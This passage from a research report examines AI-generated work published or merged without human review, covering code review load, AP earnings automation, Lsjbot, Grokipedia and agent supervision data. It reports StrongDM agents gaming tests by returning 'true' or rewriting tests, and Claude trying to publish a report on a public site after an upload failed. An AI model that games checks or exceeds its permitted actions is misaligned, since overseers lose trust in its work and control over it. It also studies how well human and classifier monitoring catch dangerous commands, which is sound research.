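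Studies conflict on whether agent code has more security problems than human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that agent code was less likely to contain a suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the program (odds ratio 0.63). Xia and Miller's scanner flagged agent code 1.14 times as often as human code per changed line, and 1.51 times as often for severe problems. Their data are more recent and cover a different mix of agents, and they counted warnings per line, while the other study measured whether any appeared. Either difference could explain the conflict.

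### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and then mainly Claude Code, so people started most of the work. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

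Monthly pull requests per active developer at one company rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. After removing company-wide trends, He et al. attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't appear to have inflated the count by splitting their work.

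The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Measure | Before or early in the rollout | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because volume also grew 3.1-fold, about nine times as many changes went through without human review. Humans still approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, so some of the remaining review may also have been nominal.

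He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Developers made more reversals than before, but reversals fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged.

If human review had been stopping many serious faults, the share of changes reversed should have risen when the unreviewed share nearly tripled. It didn't, possibly because AI reviewers caught the faults instead, newer models made fewer of them, or developers skipped review mainly on safe changes. Reversals are also a crude measure, since someone has to notice a fault and undo the change instead of patching it. He et al. conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

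When humans reviewed AI-written changes, the time from first human review to merge was about 20% longer than for other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Merges were fast in open-source projects, but that comparison doesn't hold the author constant, and many of those changes had no independent reviewer. Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code needs more rounds of review. He et al. found no increase, while *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

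The company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect. Some firms have dropped human code review, which a later section covers.

### More code, fewer extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Taking all the tools together, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, but releases (the packaged versions that users install) rose by only 30%.

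| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents a developer supervises | Agents working unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are not quite comparable. Only the commit figure includes the effect of unattended agents, because these agents can't publish releases themselves and Demirer and colleagues couldn't isolate their effect on releases. Excluding unattended agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

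These results fit with those of He and colleagues, who tracked pull requests only up to the merge. Pull requests rose by similar amounts in the two studies, to 2.09 times the baseline in the company and about 2.5 times in the GitHub data. Releases come later, after people have tested and combined the changes and decided what to ship. A team can also put twice as many changes into each release, so the number of releases understates how much new code reaches users.

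Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output is multiplied by [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where θ is how heavily the stage depends on its input and ρ reflects how easily extra input can replace human work. Their estimates imply a ρ of −3, so extra input is a poor substitute for human work.

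If θ were 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, because the people at that stage would be fully occupied.

The model assumes that agent output has no value until a human has reviewed it, so it can't show what would happen if a firm released agents' work unread. The measured gap between commits and releases doesn't depend on that assumption, but a human bottleneck is only one possible explanation for the gap. If AI tools write longer code for the same job, that would also make the early stages look more productive than they are.

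Demirer and colleagues tracked four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### Volunteer maintainers and the curl project

A company can hire reviewers or pay for automated review, but most open-source projects rely on volunteers who don't control how many submissions they receive. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found guidelines on agent use in only 21 (10.7%) of the projects it examined. Rejecting a submission can also cause trouble, as in the matplotlib incident described in a later section.

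The best-documented case of this load is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks. Its team receives security reports in which strangers describe suspected vulnerabilities rather than submit code changes, and it has to investigate each report to find out whether the claim is true. The project used to pay a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to send in whatever an AI tool produced.

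During 2025, the curl project received security reports at more than double the rate of earlier years, and many were junk. The project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. At a conference that winter, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described both the flood of poor reports and AI tools that had found flaws other software had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

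Within weeks, quality improved sharply while volume kept rising. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports had stopped and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, the same as or slightly more than in 2024, before AI reports became common. More of the rest than before described real bugs that weren't security problems. By late May, more than one report was arriving a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

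It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from better AI. curl also closed its bounty, which removed the reward for sending junk, and in March it returned to HackerOne, a platform for security reports, after taking them through GitHub for a period. In a post to fellow maintainers, quoted in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better tools. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, which never depended on curl's bounty, described the same trend. So did people from more than 20 other projects who answered an informal poll by Stenberg, though those with the same experience may have been more likely to reply.

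It is also unclear from the reports whether their senders read them before sending them. Stenberg infers the use of AI from the reports' wording and from detailed duplicates that people would be unlikely to write independently. The case is therefore good evidence of the load on recipients, but not of how much of that load came from unread output.

The recovery in report quality did not reduce the team's work. At one report a day and a 15% confirmation rate, the team confirms four or five vulnerabilities a month and investigates about 25 reports that turn out to be invalid. At the 2024 volume and the same confirmation rate, it would have investigated five or six such invalid reports a month. In one April week, the team received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* note for April 11, 2026.

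The confirmed reports are valuable because each one lets the team fix a flaw that an attacker could have found with the same tools. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record for the project. But a detailed, plausible report usually takes longer to check than obvious junk, and by May he was working more hours than ever.

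## Automated news, encyclopaedias and web publishing

Years before language models could write articles, some publishers released software-written text that nobody had checked. The older programs inserted facts from a database into fixed sentences, so they could invent little. Their records show which problems remain even when software rarely makes things up.

### Earnings stories at the Associated Press

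Reporters at the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, used to write about 300 short stories a quarter on the quarterly profits of American public companies. AP began automating the work in July 2014 and reached 3,700 stories a quarter in 2015, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. Nieman Lab (2016) gives figures of about 400 before automation and more than 4,000 by late 2015.

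In the system described in Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, analysts at Zacks Investment Research gathered numbers from company filings, press releases and stock prices. A program called Wordsmith compared the numbers with thresholds that AP's editors had set, such as how far profits had to miss forecasts to count as a large miss. This comparison determined the story's wording and whether the headline mentioned the miss. People therefore still handled the numbers for every story, but they did so before the program wrote it.

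AP gradually stopped having a person check every automated story. In July 2014, a person still checked each one, managing editor Lou Ferrara told Poynter (2014). Journalists compared the drafts with the companies' press releases and reported bugs. From October, stories could go straight to AP's customers. AP then relied on occasional spot checks, according to *For News Organizations*, part of the Tow Center's guide to automated journalism.

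Reading the early stories was useful mainly for repairing the rules that produced them. White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, quotes AP editor Philana Patterson as saying that testing had uncovered "a fair number of errors", which AP and its suppliers then fixed at the source. When the news organisation ProPublica used software to write profiles of 52,000 schools, most of the first drafts contained errors, usually a figure in the wrong part of the story. Fixing an error in the program removed it from every later profile, which no editor could have done by hand at that scale.

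AP also kept people involved in the most important stories. Its staff always added reporting to the stories on 80 companies, and editors reviewed those on another 220. With one report per company each quarter, those 300 stories were about as many as AP had previously written by hand, so nearly all the growth came from stories that no editor read.

### AP's error record

Ferrara said the error rate fell from about 7% to 1% after automation, according to Tow Center's *Potentials*. He attributed the drop mainly to fewer typos and swapped digits. Patterson also said the rate had fallen but declined to give Nieman Reports exact figures. She had traced only two published errors to the program itself.

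Even if Ferrara's figures are right, AP probably published more stories with errors than before, although each story was less likely to contain one. Seven per cent of the earlier 300 stories a quarter is 21, and 1% of the later 3,700 is 37, so AP had more corrections to make.

The 1% may be too low. The Tow Center guide reports that a web search for corrections to stories by Automated Insights, the company behind Wordsmith, listed thousands. Most were minor, such as the wrong location for a company's headquarters. At 37 errors a quarter, AP would have needed more than 13 years to make 2,000. But AP's stories appear on many sites, so the search may have counted the same correction many times, and it may have included stories by other customers of Automated Insights.

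AP attributed nearly all the remaining errors to bad data. Wordsmith also had no check for implausible results, so when Netflix split its stock in July 2015 and the data didn't reflect the split, the program reported a 71% fall in the share price. A rule that held back any story with such a large change could have stopped this story without an editor reading the other 3,699.

Human review doesn't reliably catch bad data, because a reviewer who sees only the story can't check it against an independent source. An editor at the *Los Angeles Times* approved automated reports of three Californian earthquakes that never happened. The reports were based on false official alerts.

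AP's automated stories were accurate partly because they were simple. They covered many more companies, but in less detail. Wordsmith could have explained which factors drove a company's results, as human reporters often do, but AP left that analysis out because it feared adding too much complexity too quickly.

Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu studied how AP's automated stories affected the stock market, with AP's cooperation. They found that AP had not covered 57% of the companies they studied before automation. Trading in newly covered companies' shares rose by about 38%, according to Nieman Lab. More trading doesn't necessarily make investors better off, but it is evidence that people read the stories. AP also says that automation freed about 20% of its business staff's time.

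### Lsjbot and the Cebuano Wikipedia

The second-largest edition of Wikipedia is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. A program called Lsjbot wrote almost all of it. Its creator, the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson, chose Cebuano because it is his wife's native language. She helped him write the sentence templates.

Wilson describes the method in *The World's Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*. Johansson picks a subject area and finds a database that covers it, such as GeoNames for places. He writes general sentences with gaps, and the bot fills the gaps with facts from the database. The bot then adds categories and links and saves the article, which publishes it. It works from a few hundred such templates.

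By early 2020, Lsjbot had created 5,331,028 of the edition's 5,378,570 articles, or 99.12%. Wilson gives two figures for the number of active human users, 14 and 148. At one minute per article, 148 people would each need 600 hours to read everything the bot had written, and 14 people would each need more than 6,000.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Wilson reports that Motherboard, a technology site run by Vice, reviewed a random sample of articles and found most of them "surprisingly well constructed". That judgement covers only how the articles were put together, with no error rate. *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* (Phiddian, 2025) reports that volunteers found grammatical mistakes and some factual ones, which came from imperfect translation. A faulty template can turn a correct database entry into a false sentence and will repeat the error in every article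 that uses it.

The articles were also very alike. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) tested filters that remove poor or repetitive text from Wikipedia before developers use it to train language software. One filter, which looks for near-duplicate documents, removed more from language editions where bots had written a larger share of the articles (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect). It removed much or most of the Cebuano, Waray and Swedish editions, all of which Lsjbot had worked on. Millions of articles about different villages and beetles can be accurate but vary little in wording.

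Few Filipinos read the Cebuano articles. Phiddian cites tens of thousands of page views a month from the Philippines, while the English edition gets more than 100 million there. Even 100,000 views would be one for every 60 Cebuano articles. Automation can't be the whole reason, because the Tagalog edition also gets only about 2 million. Josh Lim, one of the Tagalog edition's editors, blames a long history of devaluing native languages. But Johansson retired the bot partly because a large encyclopaedia hadn't attracted the readers and editors he had hoped for.

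AP's customers were asking for earnings stories before it automated them, while Johansson published first and hoped for readers. Unlike an old earnings story, an encyclopaedia article needs updating for as long as it stays online, so even unread articles left a small group of volunteers with ongoing work.

Swedish editors first accepted Lsjbot and later turned against it. Swedish Wikipedia has shrunk from about 3.8 million articles in 2016 to about 2.6 million. Deleting articles years later is also a form of review, but it takes volunteers a lot of work because readers and search engines have already found the text.

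Another tool, Mbabel, builds articles from a database in a similar way but saves each one as a draft for a person to expand and publish. Comparing published Mbabel and Lsjbot articles on the same subjects could show what human review adds to templates, if the comparison accounted for the tools' different databases.

### Software that chooses news for Facebook

In *AI Automated Publishing in Social Media Journalism*, Petruccio, Niemann-Lenz and Schatto-Eckrodt (2026) examined 2.6 million Facebook posts that 44 German news outlets published between 2018 and 2023. Journalists in these newsrooms still wrote the articles, but software selected some of them, adapted them for Facebook and posted them.

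Earlier research had found that human editors often favour lighter or more emotional material when adapting news for social media, a change known as softening. Petruccio and colleagues asked whether automated services increased softening and found a small difference in the opposite direction. Use of the services was associated with a marginally higher likelihood of sharing politically relevant news, and the posts generally contained less emotional language.

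The result doesn't show that the software caused the change, since the outlets chose whether to use it. It also doesn't show what happens without review. In 2023, 25 of the 44 outlets (57%) used such services, but mostly in a semi-automated way that let staff oversee topics and style. The average outlet published about 27 posts a day over the whole period, few enough for an editor to look at each one.

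Petruccio and colleagues conclude that efficient software can support news quality when newsrooms combine it with human oversight and suitable settings. This is good evidence that automated selection need not favour trivial news. But it doesn't support removing the editor, because most of these newsrooms kept one. The study measured the choice and tone of news but not its accuracy, and its data end before the current generation of language models.

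### Copying and sourcing in Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopaedia from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The company's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations (*Epistemic Substitution*, 2025). Unlike Lsjbot, Grok can choose the facts, sources and wording. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit an article directly.

The first version, 0.1, opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. A staff of 70 spending ten minutes on each article would have needed about a year to read them all. Version 0.2 followed in November, and the site later passed 6 million articles, according to The Verge's *Elon Musk’s attempt at an AI Wikipedia hasn’t been updated in months*.

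In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia version 0.1 between 28 and 30 October and compared it with the English Wikipedia of 28 October. They divided the articles into short passages, used a model to represent each passage's meaning as numbers, and scored how similar the passages in matching articles were, with identical passages scoring 1.

A notice on 56% of the articles said they were adapted from Wikipedia. Those articles had an average similarity of 0.90, and the rest averaged 0.77. Independent articles on the same subject would also resemble each other, so the scores alone don't prove copying. But Triedman and Mantzarlis also found identical text, some of it uncredited. An article on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's opening sentences, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

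Grokipedia is a poor test of unreviewed writing because it copied some of its text from Wikipedia, where volunteers had already worked on it. The articles without a Wikipedia notice are a better test, and their sourcing was worse.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
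| Articles that cite at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without a Wikipedia notice on Grokipedia | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations to sites that outside raters score at 0.6 or above, out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Most of these measures use a list made by Wikipedia's editors, which favours Wikipedia. Wikipedia also does better on the outside ratings in the last row, though by a smaller margin. Grokipedia's articles cite about twice as many sources, which could roughly double the share of articles with a blacklisted source, but that share is nine times Wikipedia's. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, but did this study independently of it.

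Sites with the lowest outside ratings made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was still 12,522 citations. These sites included a white nationalist forum and a conspiracy website that Wikipedia didn't cite. Some of Grok's rewriting helped readers. For example, it turned Wikipedia's account of one actress's career, a single long sentence listing her films, into a readable summary with a table.

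A second comparison, by researchers at two Dublin universities, covered 17,790 matched pairs of articles, drawn only from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles, according to Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that many Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, while a substantial group differed markedly. The political differences were mainly in sensitive subjects, where Grokipedia cited more right-leaning news outlets.

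The Dublin researchers found fewer references per 1,000 words in Grokipedia, while Triedman and Mantzarlis found more references per article. Both findings can be true because Grokipedia's articles are much longer. A reader checking a particular statement is less likely to find a reference for it, even though the article's reference list is longer.

Neither comparison gives the share of statements that are false. Tuquero (2025), who checked entries for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in November 2025, found them error-prone where they departed from Wikipedia. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the researcher DiResta recounts that an early entry about her repeated a false claim that her team had censored 22 million tweets. These examples show that errors were published but not how common they were. Measuring the error rate would require checking a random sample of claims from both encyclopaedias,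 preferably without the checker knowing which one each claim came from.

The figures for version 0.1 may also be out of date. Later articles appear to rely less directly on Wikipedia's text, according to *Epistemic Substitution*, and the original 885,279 articles make up only about 15% of the later total. Articles that copy less from Wikipedia would inherit less of its human review, but newer versions of Grok may also choose better sources.

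### When the automatic editor stopped

Grokipedia automated much of the editing that people do at other encyclopaedias. Grok reviewed suggested corrections and settled most of them within minutes, according to ThePrint. Many of the suggestions were also automated, with two accounts named grok and Grok Editor making 57.8% of the edit requests in data described by PPC Land.

Those accounts gradually stopped suggesting changes between March and mid-April 2026, and the whole process halted around 24 April. DiResta and Robertson (2026) revealed this in August, more than three months later, in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They found no sign that any article had changed in the meantime. When SpaceX first sold shares to the public on 12 June, several readers asked Grokipedia to add the news, but all their requests remained in review.

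An unattended publisher can therefore fail by doing nothing. The existing articles stayed online and probably looked normal to most readers, but they grew less accurate as the world changed. Reviewing outputs can't catch this failure, just as it can't catch an agent that wrongly stays silent. The stop may have been deliberate, but if somebody at xAI wanted the process to continue, a simple alarm that went off after a day without an edit would have caught the problem.

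Readers' suggestions also didn't recreate Wikipedia's community of editors. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) scored pages on each site by the kinds of contributors they attracted and found only a weak correlation (0.18) between the two sites' scores. The data cover a short period soon after Grokipedia began accepting edits, so the pattern could have changed before the process stopped.

### What else changed along with review

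In each of these cases, the publisher changed more than the amount of human reading.

| Case | Volume | Errors | Variety | Why it doesn't isolate review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | About 300 to 3,700 stories a quarter | About 7% to 1%, by AP's estimate | More companies, simpler stories | Templates also replaced human writers |
| Lsjbot | More than 5 million articles | No rate; mistakes from translation | Many near-duplicates | No equivalent set of reviewed articles |
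| German newsrooms | Effect not reported | Not measured | Slightly more political news, less emotional language | Most newsrooms kept human oversight |
| Grokipedia | 885,279 to more than 6 million articles | No rate; weaker sourcing | Many articles close to Wikipedia's | The writer, sources and editorial aims also differ |

AP's error rate fell from 7% in stories written by tired reporters to 1% in stories generated by a program that doesn't mistype. This shows that more accurate writing can more than make up for the loss of human review, at least for simple stories built on structured data. Reviewing the automated stories might have lowered the rate further.

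AP's records could come closer to an answer. For about three months in 2014, editors checked every story from Wordsmith, and after October most stories went out unchecked. The program, the subject and the data supplier stayed the same. The number of mistakes editors corrected in the last weeks of full review would fairly estimate how many extra mistakes reached customers in the first weeks after it ended. AP hasn't published that number in the accounts cited here. Comparing the published error rates of the two periods would be less useful, because AP was repairing the program throughout, so quality could have improved even though most stories were no longer checked.

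xAI could run a cleaner test on Grokipedia by having people review a random half of Grok's new articles, publishing the other half unread and asking independent checkers to count the errors in both.

Reading early drafts is probably less useful with a language model than it was with AP's and ProPublica's templates. It should still reveal faulty instructions, but a language model can also make a different mistake in each article, and correcting a source in one entry does not prevent errors in the next.

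### How much of the web AI writes

The best-known estimates of AI writing on the web come from Graphite, a company that advises websites on search rankings. It ran 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025 through AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. It counted an article as AI-generated if the detectors attributed more than half of its content to AI. UTS (2026), a newsletter article from the University of Technology Sydney, reports the share of AI-generated articles as 52%. When Graphite repeated the study in early 2026, the share was 50%.

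Graphite used two detectors the first time and three the second, and that change could easily move the result by two percentage points, so the two figures don't show that AI writing has declined. A more cautious reading is that AI's share rose quickly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and then levelled off at about half. That share is of articles, not of all the text on the internet.

Detector errors can distort such estimates more when AI wrote only a small share of the articles. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human articles and misses 5% of AI ones. If AI wrote half of the articles, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the detector would report the correct 50%. If AI wrote only 10%, it would report 14%. These errors matter more for Wikipedia because the estimated share is small. Phiddian cites one estimate that AI wrote 1% or 2% of the text and another of up to 5%.

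Human and AI writing are also hard to separate because many writers combine them. A journalist might draft an article with a chatbot and then rewrite half of it, or write it herself and have the chatbot polish every sentence. Under Graphite's threshold, each of these articles counts as either human-written or AI-written.

Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote a text, not whether anyone read it before publication. If an editor has a chatbot draft an article, then checks every fact and approves the final version, the article is AI-generated but fully reviewed. A shop that automatically imports its suppliers' product descriptions publishes human writing without reading it. AP's earnings stories in 2015 were also published unread, though no language model wrote them. Graphite's 50% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on unreviewed publishing.

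AI's share of published articles is also a poor measure of what people see. In a separate Graphite study that UTS cites, AI had generated only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. People had written 82% of the articles that ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity drew on. Search engines may rank AI articles lower because the articles are worse, or because new sites that publish in bulk have few links from other sites. In either case, an operator who publishes thousands of articles without reading them may reach far fewer readers than one would expect from their number.

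Researchers could measure unreviewed publishing directly only with publishers' records of who opened, changed and approved each item. Most content management systems could store that information. As on GitHub, though, a recorded approval wouldn't prove that anyone had read the item.

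## Developers' own reports: surveys, usage records and unread pipelines

Outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone read an agent's output. The companies that make and run agents have better records, such as which actions a user approved and how long an agent worked before someone interrupted it. Some have published figures from these records or answered researchers' surveys, and a few have described systems in which people no longer have to read what the agents write.

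### How closely people watch agents at work

Most agents in use at organisations by 2025 took few steps before a person intervened. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and based their main results on 86 systems already serving users, some as pilots. Of the 60 builders who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams. Sixteen had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one let its agent explore freely, inside a sealed test environment.

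A limit on steps doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the output. The log agent from the first section needs about four steps to fetch the log, count the errors, write the summary and post it. It could publish every half hour without reaching a ten-step limit.

Of the 31 builders who answered a question about how they judge quality, 74% said that people check whether outputs are correct, 52% used a model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, chance alone could put the true figure for human checking anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The question also covered testing during development, and the checkers could be the agent's own users, so the 74% is not the share of agents whose outputs a person reads before release.

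In the interviews, every team that used a model judge also used human reviewers. Two of these teams combined review by exception with review by sampling. The judge scored its confidence in each response, experts read the low-scoring ones, and people checked a random sample of the rest. Pan and colleagues found participants largely through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry.

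*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's usage records, reports that people gave Claude Code more freedom as they got used to it. At the time of these records, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a request and the agent's stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

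Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed, instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The figures come only from interactive sessions, so they don't measure how people supervise agents that start by themselves.

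The company had Claude classify 998,481 actions taken by agents that customers had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, which is an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Agents that monitored a system's health through regular heartbeat checks were among the most autonomous in the sample, scoring 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. A single mistake in either job does little harm. But each risk score covers only one action, so it doesn't reflect the harm of repeating a mistake 48 times a day.

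### What approval prompts catch

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully than permission prompts, or simply have more opinions about plans.

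To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, a classifier that allows or blocks actions without asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

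The study also measured how attention falls with workload, which the earlier research on human–AI teams did not. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Some of that drop may not be due to workload, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

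A catch rate of 13.6% is far below the 80% assumed in the theoretical example. At that rate, with 2% of items bad, a $5 review would pay for itself only if a bad item cost more than about $1,840, compared with $312.50 at 80%. But reading a post is a different job from approving a command, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so an engineer who would have to repair the server herself might do much better.

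Anthropic, which sells the product that did better in this comparison, didn't report in its announcement how often auto mode blocked safe commands by mistake. That rate matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

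Auto mode also checks for a narrower range of faults than a reader would, namely actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this. If the upload had worked and the report had contained the wrong figures, auto mode would have had no grounds to block it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In August, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, it announced that most Claude apps would follow, so the same kind of check will cover much more than code.

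### A million lines of code at OpenAI

Some teams no longer require anyone to read the finished work. A small team at OpenAI spent five months building an internal product without writing any of the code themselves. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that Codex wrote about a million lines and that roughly 1,500 pull requests were merged. Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven by the end. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours, well over a working year, to read the code once.

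An engineer usually starts by describing a task. Codex writes the change, reviews it, and requests reviews from other agents, then revises the code until they all approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own. The team lets few checks block a merge because the agents produce changes much faster than people can examine them. Lopopolo argues that corrections take little effort in this setting, while waiting holds up a lot of work, but concedes that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produced less.

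The automated checks include much more than a second model's opinion. Codex can start a separate copy of the product for each change, click through it in a browser, and read its logs. When someone reports a bug, the agent reproduces it, records a video of the failure, writes the fix and records a second video of the product working. Programs called linters reject code that breaks the team's rules on structure and naming, with error messages that include repair instructions for the agent.

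These checks didn't prevent a gradual decline in the quality of the code. Codex copied patterns that it found in the repository, including poor ones, and the three engineers spent every Friday, or three working days a week between them, removing what Lopopolo calls "AI slop". They later wrote their preferences down as rules and set background agents to look for violations and propose repairs on a regular schedule, so clean-up now mostly uses computing time. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute, and the system then merges them automatically.

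Lopopolo gives no defect rate, and he didn't use a comparison team to estimate that the project took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, which suggests it works well enough to be useful. But they work for the company that built it, and can probably report faults more easily than outside customers could. Lopopolo also says the team doesn't yet know whether the code will stay coherent over years.

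### StrongDM's rule against code review

StrongDM, a security company, went from making human code review optional to banning it. Its three-person AI team adopted rules that people must not write or review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, recounts that in the team's early attempts, agents passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code, since the tests were stored in the same place as the code.

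The team responded by writing scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and by keeping many of them outside the code. Simulated users work through the scenarios, and a language model judges the results. StrongDM uses "satisfaction" to mean the share of attempts that would probably satisfy a user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing real services, the agents built working imitations of Slack, Google Docs, the login service Okta and others.

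Hidden scenarios are harder to cheat than visible tests, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to include. A high average satisfaction score can also hide a serious fault. In a hypothetical run where 9,990 of 10,000 attempts succeed, satisfaction is 99.9%, even if the other ten give a former employee access to the payroll. The actual product does manage user permissions, and Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, calls security software the last thing one would expect a team to build this way.

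The imitation services could contain the same mistakes as the product, because agents wrote both. If an agent misreads Okta's documentation, the product may work with the imitation but fail with the real Okta. The team reduced this risk by requiring its imitations to work with popular software libraries written for the real services. Those libraries provide an outside check, at least on the features they use.

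The method is expensive. McCarthy tells other teams to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison, who saw a demonstration in October 2025, puts that at $20,000 a month and says the idea interests him far less at that price.

McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way, but it does not show how reliable the software is, because it contains no count of faults found by customers. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the approach also upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does. If a permission fault exposes a customer's data, nobody at the company will have approved the code that caused it.

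### Mathematics with and without a proof check

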